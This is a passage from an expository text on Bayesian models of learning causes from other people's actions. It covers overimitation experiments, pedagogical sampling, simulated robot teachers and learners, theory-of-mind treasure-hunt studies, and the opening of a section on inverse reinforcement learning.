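The sign ∝ means the learner divides by the total over all combinations of S and U, so the probabilities add up to 1. To get the probability of a causal structure S alone, the learner adds up the probabilities of S combined with every possible U.

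Causal learning that ignores the demonstrator's reasons uses only P(E | A, S) and P(S). Including those reasons adds the term P(A | S, U), which depends on the same S, so the demonstrator's choice also becomes evidence about causes. The formula still treats the action as an intervention when calculating its effects, so it does not correct for the effect of warmth when a coworker tends the flowers only on warm days.

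### The two liquids worked through

Goodman and colleagues illustrate the model with a reward of 6 for the desired outcome, minus 1 for each action, and a causal strength of 0.85. A liquid that works alone therefore revives the flowers 85 per cent of the time, as does the pair if both liquids are necessary. If either liquid is enough, pouring both fails only when each fails independently, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.15² = 0.9775. To simplify the calculation, we set β to 1 and assume that the coworker certainly wants the flowers to live and that they never recover by themselves. Before seeing anything, the learner considers four structures equally likely.

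The coworker can pour blue, yellow, both or neither. If only blue works, pouring blue alone has a value of 6 × 0.85 − 1 = 4.1. Pouring both has a value of 6 × 0.85 − 2 = 3.1, because adding yellow subtracts another 1 and brings no benefit. Pouring yellow alone has a value of −1, and pouring neither has a value of 0. The table gives the values for all four structures.

| What revives the flowers | Pour neither | Blue alone | Yellow alone | Both | Probability of pouring both |
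|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only blue | 0 | 4.1 | −1 | 3.1 | 0.265 |
| Only yellow | 0 | −1 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 0.265 |
| Either one | 0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.865 | 0.282 |
| Both together | 0 | −1 | −1 | 3.1 | 0.927 |

The last column comes from the softmax rule. For "only blue", the exponentials of the four values are 1, 60.3, 0.4 and 22.2, which add up to 83.9, and 22.2/83.9 = 0.265. For "either one", they are 1, 60.3, 60.3 and 47.7, and 47.7/169.4 = 0.282. For "both together", they are 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 22.2, and 22.2/23.9 = 0.927. The last probability is much higher because a coworker who knows that the flowers need both liquids has little reason to do anything but pour both, and will usually pour just one if one is enough.

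The learner then multiplies this probability by the probability that the flowers recover. With equal priors, nothing else is needed.

| What revives the flowers | Probability of recovery after both | Conclusion from events alone | Recovery × choice | Conclusion from events and choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only blue | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.85 × 0.265 = 0.225 | 0.15 |
| Only yellow | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.85 × 0.265 = 0.225 | 0.15 |
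| Either one | 0.9775 | 0.28 | 0.9775 × 0.282 = 0.275 | 0.18 |
| Both together | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.85 × 0.927 = 0.788 | 0.52 |

Using the events alone, the learner divides each recovery probability by their sum, 3.5275, and gets 0.85/3.5275 = 0.24 for "both together". When the learner also accounts for the coworker's choice to use two bottles, the products sum to 1.513, and the probability of "both together" rises to 0.788/1.513 = 0.52. The flowers' recovery barely distinguishes the four structures, so nearly all of this increase comes from considering why the coworker used two bottles.

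Prior knowledge can outweigh that reasoning. Suppose the coworker drinks the yellow liquid and pours the blue one on the flowers. The learner now gives only a 0.15 chance that yellow has any effect on the flowers, instead of 0.5. The structure without a yellow link gets a weight of 0.85, and each of the three with one gets 0.15:

- only blue: 0.85 × 0.225 = 0.191
- only yellow: 0.15 × 0.225 = 0.034
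- either one: 0.15 × 0.275 = 0.041
- both together: 0.15 × 0.788 = 0.118

The total is 0.384. "Only blue" now has a probability of 0.191/0.384 = 0.50, and "both together" has 0.118/0.384 = 0.31. The choice still raises the probability of "both together", which would be 0.11 based on the events alone. The two answers are equally probable when the prior for the yellow link is about 0.22, and their relative probabilities change gradually as the prior moves above or below that value.

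The size of the effect depends on how careful the learner thinks the coworker is. With β at 0, the coworker pours at random and the probability of "both together" returns to 0.24. With β at 3, it reaches 0.76. The effect also depends on the reward for recovery. If either liquid would do, adding the second raises the chance of recovery by 0.1275, which isn't worth its cost of 1 when the reward is 6. Above a reward of about 7.8, the second liquid is worth adding, and a sensible coworker might pour both as insurance. Goodman and colleagues report that the general pattern holds over a wide range of parameters, but a learner who underestimates how much the coworker cares about the flowers will treat the second bottle as stronger evidence than it is that both liquids are needed.

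### How people's judgements compare with the model

Goodman and colleagues tested the model on 15 adults. They wrote nine stories like the one about the nursery, three each about mechanical, biological and chemical systems. Every participant read all nine and divided $100 among five possible answers for each, the fifth being that the effect had nothing to do with either action. (The model also explains why people should bet little on this. With the numbers above, a coworker who knew that both liquids were useless would pour both only 7 per cent of the time.)

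Each story had three versions. As in the nursery story, participants favoured "both together" when a coworker performed both actions. In another version, "you" find the two liquids among an absent coworker's supplies and pour them yourself. Bets on "both together" fell and were no longer significantly higher than bets on "either one". The model predicts this, because readers of that version have no reason to think the person pouring knows anything. Bets on "both together" were still slightly higher, and informal interviews suggested that some participants had imagined themselves as knowing what they were doing.

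In the last version, one action was an unlikely cause, such as drinking the yellow liquid, and bets on "both together" fell again. The more plausible the adults found this cause, the more they bet on "both together", and plausibility explained 43 per cent of the variation in these bets. Lyons, Young and Keil had suggested that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as causes unless something obvious, such as a lack of physical contact, switches the process off, but the adults showed no such switch. Goodman and colleagues argue that the same gradual weighing could produce overimitation, in which children copy steps that contribute nothing to the result, if children have weaker expectations than adults about what can cause what.

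The experiment was small, and its statistical tests treat the 45 bets in each version as if 45 people had made them. Its stories also stated explicitly what the person did. *Learning from Agentic Actions* (Teo and Ong, 2021) instead showed animations to 171 participants. An agent approached a closed metal door, pushed a blue box and then a pink one, and returned to the door, which opened nine seconds after the second push. The agent was a human for some participants and a robot vacuum cleaner for others. A third group saw the human push the blue box and the robot push the pink one. Participants then rated how likely it was that the blue box, the pink box, both, or blue followed by pink had opened the door.

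Teo and Ong's model has the same core as the earlier one, but it assumes the goal is to open the door. It also accounts for the order of the actions, favors short explanations, and allows for a few random movements, since people don't always act efficiently. For the robot, their original model leaves out goals and only checks which explanations fit the events.

Some results followed the predictions. People rated "blue then pink" higher when the human had pushed both boxes than when the robot had (p = 0.048, barely significant) or when each had pushed one. When each pushed one box, people favoured the human's box over the robot's. But ratings for "both boxes" hardly differed between the three groups, and they should have differed more if people drew that conclusion only from a purposeful agent.

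Teo and Ong measured misfit by the largest gap between the model's cumulative distribution of ratings and the participants', on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.01 for the human, 0.16 for the robot and 0.13 for the pair. For the robot and the pair, the model favoured single boxes, while participants favoured combinations. One reason may be that participants saw the robot as purposeful. They rated its intention to open the door at 5.66 out of 7, compared with 6.38 for the human. When Teo and Ong treated the robot as mostly purposeful, its gap fell to 0.04. When they allowed that the human and the robot might be cooperating, the pair's gap fell to 0.03.

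Both repairs are plausible, but Teo and Ong chose the weights to fit the ratings they were trying to explain, so the improved fit is weak evidence. They acknowledge the simpler possibility that people who know nothing about a device tend to think everything that happened was necessary. The higher ratings for "blue then pink" when the demonstrator was human suggest that goals matter somewhat, but a general preference for combinations could explain much of the rest. A robot that people really regard as aimless would be a better comparison.

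Both models also start with the demonstrator's behaviour already divided into actions, whereas a learner in real life sees continuous movement. When someone arriving home puts down the shopping, searches a bag, turns a key and then turns a doorknob, it isn't obvious where one action stops and the next starts. Buchsbaum, Seiver and colleagues (2012), in *Learning about Causes from People and about People as Causes*, treat this as another joint inference, in which the learner works out the actions and the causes together. They adapted a model of how listeners find words in a stream of speech, where syllables that often occur together probably belong to the same word. In their version, small movements that regularly occur together probably form one action, and such a group is also more likely to be a cause than an arbitrary stretch of movement is. A stretch that reliably comes before an effect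 is also more likely to be an action. They report that adults can make this joint inference from videos of continuous movement.

### When the demonstrator is mistaken or the learner misreads the goal

Suppose that blue alone revives the flowers, but the coworker wrongly believes that they need both. The coworker pours both, the flowers recover, and a learner who relies on the knowledgeable-agent assumption gives a probability of 0.52 to the coworker's false belief and 0.15 to the truth. If the same thing happens with two more batches of flowers, the probability of the false belief rises to 0.92. These results can't correct the learner, because flowers given both recover 85 per cent of the time under either structure. Pouring blue alone once could, because a recovery would show that the flowers don't need both.

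The lift attendant from the beginning is a case of this kind if she believes that her button works. Suppose that an open door has a utility of 6 for her when the lift is there, and that a press has a utility of −1. When she heard the lift, she would press the button 99 per cent of the time if she knew that it worked, and 27 per cent of the time if she knew that it did nothing. For a learner who assumes that she knows which is true, each press therefore multiplies the odds in favour of a working button by 3.7, and five presses bring them to nearly 700 to 1. This learner becomes almost certain that a dead button works, whereas one who considered only the events would have stayed undecided, since both buildings produce the same record.

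A coworker who doesn't know what the liquids do is less likely to mislead the learner, provided the learner knows this. If the coworker thinks all four structures are equally likely, pouring a single liquid has an average chance of 0.425 of working and a value of 1.55, while pouring both has an average chance of 0.88 and a value of 3.29. The coworker then pours both 72 per cent of the time under every structure, so the choice cancels out and the learner is back at 0.24.

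To allow for such cases, the learner can give the demonstrator's beliefs their own variable, B:

P(S, U, B | A, E) ∝ P(E | A, S) × P(A | B, U) × P(B | S) × P(S) × P(U)

Outcomes depend on the true causal structure S, but the demonstrator chooses actions based on their beliefs about it, B. P(B | S) describes how closely those beliefs follow the truth, and the knowledgeable-agent assumption is the special case in which they always match. If the learner thinks the coworker is equally likely to know the structure or to have no idea, the probability of "both together" is 0.35.

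Misreading the goal causes similar errors. A coworker who only wanted to empty two old bottles would pour both whatever the liquids did, so a learner who assumed the goal was to save the flowers would be wrong to raise the probability of "both together" from 0.24 to 0.52. If the learner instead considers the two goals equally likely beforehand, and emptying both bottles is also worth 6, the formula gives "both together" a probability of 0.33. The probability that the coworker was emptying bottles is then 0.69, because that goal makes a double pour likely under every structure, while saving the flowers makes it likely under only one. A second goal can mislead the learner even if the first guess was right. For example, a coworker might add blue to save the flowers and yellow to brighten their petals, in which case yellow plays no part in keeping them alive.

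Watching the same pour again won't separate these explanations, and the same problem arises when machines infer rewards from behaviour. The learner needs to see the coworker in a situation where the explanations predict different actions. If the nearest flowers are healthy, for example, a coworker with bottles to empty will pour on them anyway, but one who only wants to save dying flowers will leave them alone.

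## Deciding which demonstrated steps matter and how far to trust the demonstrator

A learner who has a good idea of the demonstrator's goal still has to decide which steps to copy. Buchsbaum (2013), in *Learning Causal Structure in Social, Statistical and Imagined Contexts*, gives the example of someone who wipes their hands on a paper towel before opening a jar of peanut butter. A person who sees this once might think the wiping helps to open the jar. Copying it would take a few seconds, whereas leaving out a necessary step because it looked pointless could make the whole attempt fail. The choice depends on how well the learner understands the object and how much the demonstrator seems to know.

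### A box with a useless bolt

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, tested what happens when the learner can see that a step is useless. They built two puzzle boxes, identical except that one was clear and the other opaque. Food lay at the bottom of a sloping tube behind a small door in the front. The demonstrator hit a bolt on top of the box three times, removed it and poked a stick into the hole underneath, where a barrier kept the stick away from the tube. The demonstrator then opened the door, pushed the stick into the tube and pulled out the food. With the clear box, the learner could see the barrier stop the stick.

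Twelve chimpanzees aged two to six at a sanctuary in Uganda watched this three times before their first attempt and once more before each of the next two. With the opaque box, they poked the stick into both holes. With the clear box, they tended to ignore the top and go straight to the door. Some started with the clear box and others with the opaque one, so practice is unlikely to explain the difference. Chimpanzees naturally poke sticks into holes, and these may have learned only where to poke, but either way they used what they could see of the mechanism.

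Children aged three and four copied the useless steps with both boxes, a behavior called overimitation. Researchers have since found it in infants of about 14 months and in adults. Humans understand mechanisms better than the other species tested, so it is odd that the children used that understanding less.

### Demonstrations that vary

Buchsbaum points out that in most studies of overimitation, children see a single demonstration or exact repetitions of it. If the demonstrator removes the bolt every time, children can't tell from the repetition whether removing it is necessary or just a habit. But if the demonstrator sometimes changes a step and still gets the result, the step probably doesn't matter. In an experiment published in 2011, Buchsbaum, Griffiths, Gopnik and Shafto tested whether preschoolers notice this.

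The experimenter told 81 children, whose average age was four and a half, that she didn't know how a new toy worked. She then tried five sequences of three actions, such as knocking, stretching and rolling, and performed each sequence twice. Every sequence ended with the same action, but only some made the toy play music. Each child then had one turn. The researchers recorded what the child did up to the first time they performed that final action, then secretly started the music, whatever the child had done before.

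In the table, each letter is an action and a plus sign means music followed. The last row comes from a second experiment with 27 other children, in which the experimenter said she knew the toy and would show the child how it worked.

| What the children saw | Copied a whole successful sequence | Did only B, then C | Did only C | Did something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC+, DEC, ABC+, EDC, ABC+ | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
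| ABC+, ADC, DBC+, AEC, EBC+ | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| ABC+, ADC+, DBC+, AEC+, EBC+ | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| The sequences in the second row, from a teacher | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

In the second row, the first action varied, and music followed whenever B and C came last. Seven children did only B and C, although nobody had shown them that pair by itself. The children in the third row saw the same movements, but the toy always played, so C alone was a good candidate for the cause. Eight of them did only C, and none did only B and C. Only the outcomes differed between these two groups, so the children must have been tracking which actions came before music.

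Buchsbaum's model treats the child as choosing among hypotheses. Each hypothesis, h, is a set of action sequences, any of which starts the music. The candidates are the demonstrated sequences and their endings, so ABC contributes ABC, BC and C. A hypothesis drops out as soon as it gets one demonstration wrong. If ADC fails, for example, C can't be enough. The remaining hypotheses keep their prior probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. The prior multiplies p(a) for every sequence a in the set by 1 − p(a) for every candidate outside it, where

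p(a) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × exp(−β(n − 2)))

and n is the number of actions in the sequence. A value of p below 0.5 means that the child expects few ways to start the music. A positive β means that the child expects longer sequences to be causes, perhaps because adults seldom do things for nothing. The values that best fitted the children's behaviour were p = 0.1 and β = 1.4. These make p(a) 0.31 for a sequence of three actions, 0.10 for two and 0.03 for one.

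The odds of including a sequence are p(a)/(1 − p(a)), which is 0.45 for three actions and 0.11 for two. In the first row, either ABC or BC alone explains everything, and ABC is about four times as probable (0.45 against 0.11). In the second row, BC alone still explains everything, with odds of 0.11. Without BC, the child needs three sequences, ABC, DBC and EBC, with combined odds of 0.45³ = 0.09. The two explanations are almost equally probable, so some children should copy three actions and others two.

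To predict what a child does, the model picks a hypothesis according to its probability and then picks one of that hypothesis's sequences at random. The predictions correlated with the children's choices at 0.93. This is weaker support for the model than such a high correlation would usually be, because Buchsbaum fitted both parameters to the same few proportions and the comparison leaves out the 25 children who did something else. Each child also had only one turn, so the averages would look alike whether individual children weighed several hypotheses or each settled on one.

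The teaching experiment is a better test because Buchsbaum kept the parameters fixed. As the model predicted, children shifted from the pair to the whole sequence. Buchsbaum and colleagues later wrote that almost all of these children reproduced a complete sequence, but in the published counts only 14 of 27 reproduced one that had worked. The number of children who reproduced the pair fell from seven to none, which is a clearer change.

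### Three explanations of overimitation

Lyons, Young and Keil suggested in 2007 that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as causes. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, call this the automatic causal encoding hypothesis. If it is right, the children with the clear box believed that poking the top hole helped. The hypothesis explains why children copy steps that look useless to an adult observer. According to Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, it also explains why letting children explore the apparatus doesn't eliminate the copying.

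The best evidence for automatic, indiscriminate copying may come from a zoo. *Social Learning in the Real-World* describes visitors, adults as well as children, who copied useless steps at high rates even though they didn't know they were in an experiment and had no social interaction with the person they copied. But an automatic process should produce near-total copying with little flexibility, and the children in Buchsbaum's study copied whole sequences half as often when the first action varied. According to the review *The functions of imitative behaviour in humans*, children also overimitate more in difficult tasks, and they prefer to copy adults in new tasks and other children in familiar ones.

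The second explanation is that copying rests on a reasonable inference from the actions of someone who knows more. If an adult who knows the box bothers to remove the bolt, the bolt probably matters. Goodman and colleagues suggested this explanation from their model of goals and causes, and Shafto, Goodman and Frank (2012), in *Learning from others*, call overimitation sensible for a learner surrounded by knowledgeable people. The shift Buchsbaum found when the demonstrator became a teacher supports this explanation, since the children saw the same actions and outcomes in both cases.

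However, this explanation is hard to reconcile with the increase in overimitation between the ages of two and five. Older children know more about boxes and sticks, so their own knowledge should increasingly outweigh an adult's odd behaviour. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* also reports that adults copy useless tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers do.

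Marsh and colleagues asked children what they thought of the useless steps. They gave 94 children aged five to eight simple tasks, such as getting a toy duck out of a box. The demonstrator unfastened the box, tapped the top twice with a finger and took off the lid. The experimenter then asked the child to get the duck out as quickly as possible. Many children tapped the box, and older children copied more useless steps than younger ones. At the end, the children rated each step on a scale from sensible (a smartly dressed man) to silly (a clown). They were more likely to copy useless steps they rated as silly than ones they rated as sensible.

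This is hard to reconcile with the idea that children copy because they misunderstand the object, but easier to reconcile with the idea that they copy out of caution. Copying a step is worthwhile whenever the chance that it matters, multiplied by the value of the reward, exceeds the effort it takes. Two taps take almost no effort, so even a child who thought they had a 2 per cent chance of mattering might include them. Some researchers call this strategy "copy-all, refine later". The ratings also came after the children had opened all the boxes, and some steps may have seemed sillier in hindsight. But caution doesn't explain why children would copy more as they grow older and have less reason to be unsure.

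The third kind of explanation is social. Children may copy because they want to be like the demonstrator and get along with them, or because they think the demonstration shows the proper way to do something. Marsh and colleagues cite studies in which children copied more from a sociable demonstrator than from an aloof one, copied more after watching scenes of ostracism, and protested when someone else left out a useless step. In their own experiment, older children copied more from a person in the room than from a video. A growing sensitivity to other people would also explain why children copy more as they get older.

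Some results also count against the social explanation. Marsh and colleagues expected eye contact to increase copying, as it does for unconscious mimicry, but the older children copied more without it. The zoo visitors had little reason to please a stranger who wasn't interacting with them. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* found that children copied kind and unkind demonstrators equally at first, and favoured the kind one only once they knew of several ways to do the task. A wish to fit in can't explain why Buchsbaum's second and third groups behaved differently after seeing identical movements.

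The dual-process result suggests a way to combine these explanations. A child who knows only one way to get the reward may copy it for practical reasons, whoever demonstrated it. Once the child knows another way, copying the first is a choice, and social reasons have more influence. This is plausible, but it doesn't obviously explain the behavior of the zoo visitors, who were old enough to find a shorter way themselves.

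### Comparisons across cultures

Marsh and colleagues mention a study of Kalahari Bushman children aged 2 to 13 that also found overimitation increasing with age. Early comparisons found little difference between Western and other populations, but Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, objected that every non-Western group compared had a long history of close contact with Western culture. They gave a similar task to two neighbouring Congo Basin peoples with less such contact, the Aka, who are hunter-gatherers, and the Ngandu, who are farmers, and found that overimitation varied. This would be unexpected if overimitation were an automatic process common to all children. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* found that boys copied more useless steps than girls in both France and Serbia, which none of the three explanations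 obviously predicts.

Such comparisons depend heavily on method. Marin and colleagues point out that most researchers use a puzzle box with a reward inside and record only whether a child performed each useless action. A child who taps once then gets the same score as one who taps five times, and a child who changes the order of the steps may get full marks. In many customs, the number and order of the actions are essential. Prayers can require a fixed number of repetitions, and the depth of a bow in Japan depends on the occasion. A test that ignores such details could miss the copying that norms would explain best. Rewards can also affect the results, because a child who badly wants the toy inside may care more about speed or about avoiding risk.

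### How much the demonstrator knows

The rational explanation works only if children pay attention to what the demonstrator knows. Kushnir, Wellman and Gelman found in 2008 that children's causal inferences depend on the social situation, and Buchsbaum and colleagues cite this work as evidence that children consider whether an adult is knowledgeable. Preschoolers are also more willing to believe someone who has been accurate before or who speaks with confidence. Unlike adults, they don't seem to notice how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy. A demonstrator who is always confident but sometimes wrong could therefore mislead children more easily than adults.

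A learner can estimate what a demonstrator knows and what causes what at the same time. Suppose the learner initially thinks a demonstrator is equally likely to know which of two blocks starts a machine or to be guessing. Someone who knows picks the right block 95 per cent of the time, and a guesser picks it half the time. After three successes, the probability that the demonstrator knows is 0.95³/(0.95³ + 0.5³) = 0.87. If the fourth attempt fails, it falls to 0.41, below the initial 0.5. One failure outweighs three successes because the learner expects a knowledgeable demonstrator to make almost no mistakes. If the machine were less reliable, the same failure would be weaker evidence about the demonstrator.

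A demonstrator can also be knowledgeable but unhelpful. Shafto and colleagues describe a model in which the learner infers both what an informant knows and whether the informant means well. A model of knowledge alone was enough to explain whom three-year-olds trusted, but the fuller model better explained the choices of four-year-olds. The younger children may assume that anyone who knows the answer will give it.

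### What a teacher's choice adds

A person who wants a result chooses an action that produces it. A teacher chooses an action that will lead the learner to the right conclusion. Let h be a hypothesis about how something works, a the demonstrated action and e its effect. Pedagogical sampling, as Shafto and Goodman developed it, consists of two statements that depend on each other:

P(teacher chooses a | h) ∝ P(learner believes h | a, e)

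P(learner believes h | a, e) ∝ P(e | a, h) × P(teacher chooses a | h) × P(h)

The first statement means that the teacher favours actions that would make the learner believe the truth. The second is Bayes' rule for a learner who knows this about the teacher. Because each refers to the other, the calculation needs a starting point, which is usually a learner who treats the action as random.

Shafto and colleagues work through a box with two buttons. A man called Bob presses both, and a light comes on. Button A alone may control the light, or button B alone, or the light may need both, and the learner considers these equally likely. (A fourth possibility, that neither button does anything, drops out when the light comes on.)

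| | Bob presses at random | Bob wants the light on | Bob is teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that he presses both if A alone works | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Probability that he presses both if the light needs both | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Learner's belief that the light needs both | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

In the first column, Bob picks one of four actions, including doing nothing. The second column follows the same reasoning as the nursery example, except that the model ignores effort, so if A alone works, Bob is equally likely to press A or both. The learner's belief is 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.50.

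If Bob is teaching and A alone works, he considers what a learner would conclude from each action. A learner who assumes random presses would believe that A alone works with probability 1 after seeing him press A, but only 1/3 after seeing him press both. Bob chooses each action in proportion to that belief, so he presses both with probability (1/3)/(1 + 1/3) = 0.25. If a learner who knows Bob is teaching this way sees him press both, the learner's belief that the light needs both rises to 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.67.

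The learner can repeat the reasoning with a teacher who anticipates this better-informed learner. The belief then rises to 0.78, then to 0.83, and approaches 1 with further repetitions. In the limit, the learner is sure that a good teacher would never press both buttons if one were enough. Real learners may not reason through many such steps.

Whether the demonstrator is teaching or just wants a result matters more when the learner is asking what else an object can do. In another of Shafto and colleagues' examples, Tim pulls a knob on a complicated toy, the toy squeaks, and Tim stops. The toy may have one function or two. If Tim simply likes squeaking, he has no reason to show a second function, so the learner stays at 0.50 for each possibility. A teacher would want to show both functions if there were two. By the same calculation as before, a teacher shows exactly one function with probability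 0.60 if the toy has one, and with probability 0.27 if it has two. The learner's belief that the toy has only one function becomes 0.60/(0.60 + 0.27) = 0.69, and again approaches 1 with further steps.

### When teaching narrows exploration

Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues tested this prediction in 2011 with a toy like Tim's. Shafto and colleagues report that some children saw a knowledgeable adult deliberately show them that pulling a knob made a squeak, while others saw an adult produce the squeak by accident. When the children then played with the toy, those who had been taught tried fewer actions and discovered fewer of its other functions. In a further study, children also explored less after being taught than after seeing an adult make the toy squeak for the adult's own purposes.

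If the model is right, the children had good reason to think that a helpful person would have shown them anything else worth knowing. But this inference can mislead them, because a teacher who knows only one function of four, or runs out of time, gives the same demonstration as one who has shown everything. Children can also be misled over many lessons. Shafto and colleagues cite research by McNeil on the equals sign, which early mathematics problems usually present in the form 2 + 1 = 3 and seldom as 3 = 2 + 1. Children who assume that their teachers chose representative problems may draw the wrong conclusion about what the sign means.

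A learner can also mistake someone for a teacher. If button A alone works and Bob only wants light, he presses both buttons half the time. When he does, a learner who assumes he is teaching and follows the reasoning to its end becomes certain that the light needs both. A learner who correctly assumed he was only turning on a light would give that a probability of 0.50. With Tim's toy, the mistaken learner stops exploring, although Tim never meant to suggest that there was nothing else to find.

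It therefore matters how children tell whether somebody is teaching them. In *Why Do Child-Directed Interactions Support Imitative Learning in Young Children?*, Shneidman, Todd and Woodward (2014) showed 18-month-olds odd ways of operating six toys, such as pressing a toy horse against the upper arm to make a sound. The demonstrator looked at and spoke to 16 infants. Another 16 watched two adults who talked only to each other, in the same lively voices. Both groups learned from what they saw, but the infants the adult addressed copied more of the odd actions. They hadn't looked at the demonstration for longer, so extra attention doesn't seem to explain the difference.

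By the age of two, children copied even when the demonstrator ignored them and talked on the phone about something else. Perhaps they had become better at learning from people who aren't teaching, or perhaps they had come to treat almost any adult's action as worth copying. Imitation alone can't distinguish these possibilities. Measuring how much they explored afterwards would help, because only a child who thought the adult was teaching should explore less.

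### Machine learners and artificial teachers

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, applied similar ideas to simulated robots. A teacher and a learner each use a robot arm to move three coloured blocks. There are 35 possible goals, such as putting two blocks close together or building a pyramid. The learner infers the goal from the demonstration by inverse planning, using its own policy as the model of how the teacher chooses actions.

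Suppose the red and green blocks are close together, the blue one is farther away, and the goal is to bring blue close to green. An ordinary teacher may move the blue block to the other two, so an observer can't tell whether the goal involved green or red. It is better to move the green block to the blue one, away from red. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained a "pedagogical" teacher to prefer such demonstrations by giving it an extra reward whenever it could infer the goal from its own movements. In a set of deliberately ambiguous situations, 9 per cent of its demonstrations were ambiguous, compared with 64 per cent for the ordinary, or "naive", teacher.

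They also gave half of the learners the same kind of extra reward, for movements from which the learner could infer its own goal. They call these learners "pragmatic" and the rest "literal". The table shows the results for 100 demonstrations per goal. The last two columns show the rate of inferring the right goal multiplied by the rate of reaching goals, a rough measure of how often the learner does both.

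| Teacher and learner | Infers the right goal | Reaches goals | Both, 100 demonstrations | Both, 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 31% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Naive, pragmatic | 61% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical, literal | 50% | 63% | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69% | 89% | 0.62 | 0.82 |

Both changes helped, and they helped most when demonstrations were scarce. With 100 demonstrations, changing the learner helped more than changing the teacher. When the demonstrator wasn't teaching (second row), the pragmatic learner dropped from 0.62 to 0.52, but still did far better than a literal learner with the same naive teacher.

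A mistaken belief in teaching could still do harm. The pragmatic learner doesn't model the teacher or assume anything about why the teacher chose a particular movement. It has learned to act in ways that distinguish different goals, which makes its own policy a better guide to anyone's goals. Unlike most observers, it was also told by the teacher after each demonstration whether its guess about the goal was right, and it stored the demonstration only if so. A demonstrator who wasn't teaching would do more harm to a learner that reasoned as in the button example and received no such feedback. The task also tests only inference about goals, not about which movements cause what.

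### Choosing between watching and exploring

*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a treasure hunt on a grid to study how people choose between watching someone else and finding out for themselves. Coloured barriers block some treasure chests, and to pass a barrier the player needs an amulet of the same colour. Several wizards stand on the map, but only one of each colour has the amulet, and the player doesn't know which. Another character does know, and is heading for a chest that may or may not be the one the player is after. At every turn, the player either moves or watches the other character move, and watching carries a smaller penalty than moving.

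The researchers' model works out whether watching is worth the price. It considers each hypothesis i about what the other character wants and believes, with probability pᵢ. Under that hypothesis, Tᵢ is the number of turns the player would have to watch before learning what there is to learn, and Cᵢ is what it would still cost to reach the chest afterwards. If c is the cost of watching for one turn, then

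expected cost of watching = Σ pᵢ × (c × Tᵢ + Cᵢ)

The player should watch first if the expected loss of points is lower than from setting off now. Suppose that setting off now would lose the player 60 points and that each turn of watching loses 1 point. If the other character needs the same amulet, the player will identify the right wizard after six turns and then lose 40 points travelling, a total of 46. If the character is going elsewhere, this will be clear after two turns, and the player will still lose 60 points travelling, a total of 62. If both cases are equally likely, the expected loss from watching is 0.5 × 46 + 0.5 × 62 = 54 points, so the player should watch. If the chance of a shared need is only 10 per cent, the expected loss is 60.4 points and the player should leave at once. The model repeats this comparison every turn, using inverse planning to update the probabilities.

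Across 54 versions of the game, the model spent 76.7 points on average and people spent 77.4. A simpler program that always watched until the other character met a wizard or stopped moving spent 86.0. One that weighed costs but assumed that the other character shared its goal spent 83.7, and one that inferred goals but never considered exploring on its own spent 78.9. Inferring goals accounted for most of the saving. Results varied across maps, with standard errors of around 4 points, so the smallest of these differences may not be meaningful on its own. How long people watched is more informative. The full model's predictions for each map correlated with people's watching times at 0.83, and the simpler programs' predictions were much less accurate.

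*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger series of experiments with 321 people. Participants lost 3 points for a move, 5 for approaching a wizard and 1 for watching. The researchers set all of the model's parameters in advance. The model scored 0.89 for agreement with participants on the number of turns spent watching, where 1 is perfect agreement, and none of the alternatives scored above 0.21.

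In the last experiment, players could watch either an expert, who knew where the amulet was, or a novice, who didn't. Players didn't always prefer the expert, because on a map with few wizards, a novice standing near one could be the better choice. The game no longer announced whether a wizard had handed over the amulet, but players could tell from the novice's next move, since a novice who had the amulet would head for the chest and one who didn't would look for another wizard. On a map with many wizards, ruling out one helped little, and players preferred the expert. Someone who lacks knowledge can be informative if the learner can see how they react to what they find out.

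People still watched more than the model recommended. Ying and colleagues suggest that the players may have been curious, or may have wanted more evidence than the payoff justified. Some of this extra watching might be sensible outside the game, where an observer can't be sure that an expert really is one. The game's characters also never act for the player's benefit. Adding teachers would be difficult, because a teacher's movements depend on what the teacher thinks the learner still needs to know, and the learner would have to infer that too.

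## Recovering rewards and beliefs with inverse reinforcement learning

Players in the treasure hunt knew the map's rules and worked out another character's goal from a few of its moves. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts the same task for long sequences of actions and outputs a reward that a machine can pursue itself. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* that the approach is appealing because a reward is the most compact statement of a demonstrator's objective and a learner can easily take it to new environments. Whether the reward still works there depends on what the learner knows about causes.

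### The standard problem

The learner starts with the possible states, the available actions, and the dynamics, P(s′ | s, a), which give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. It also has recordings of a demonstrator moving from state to state. The reward R is unknown, so the learner searches for one that makes the recorded actions sensible.

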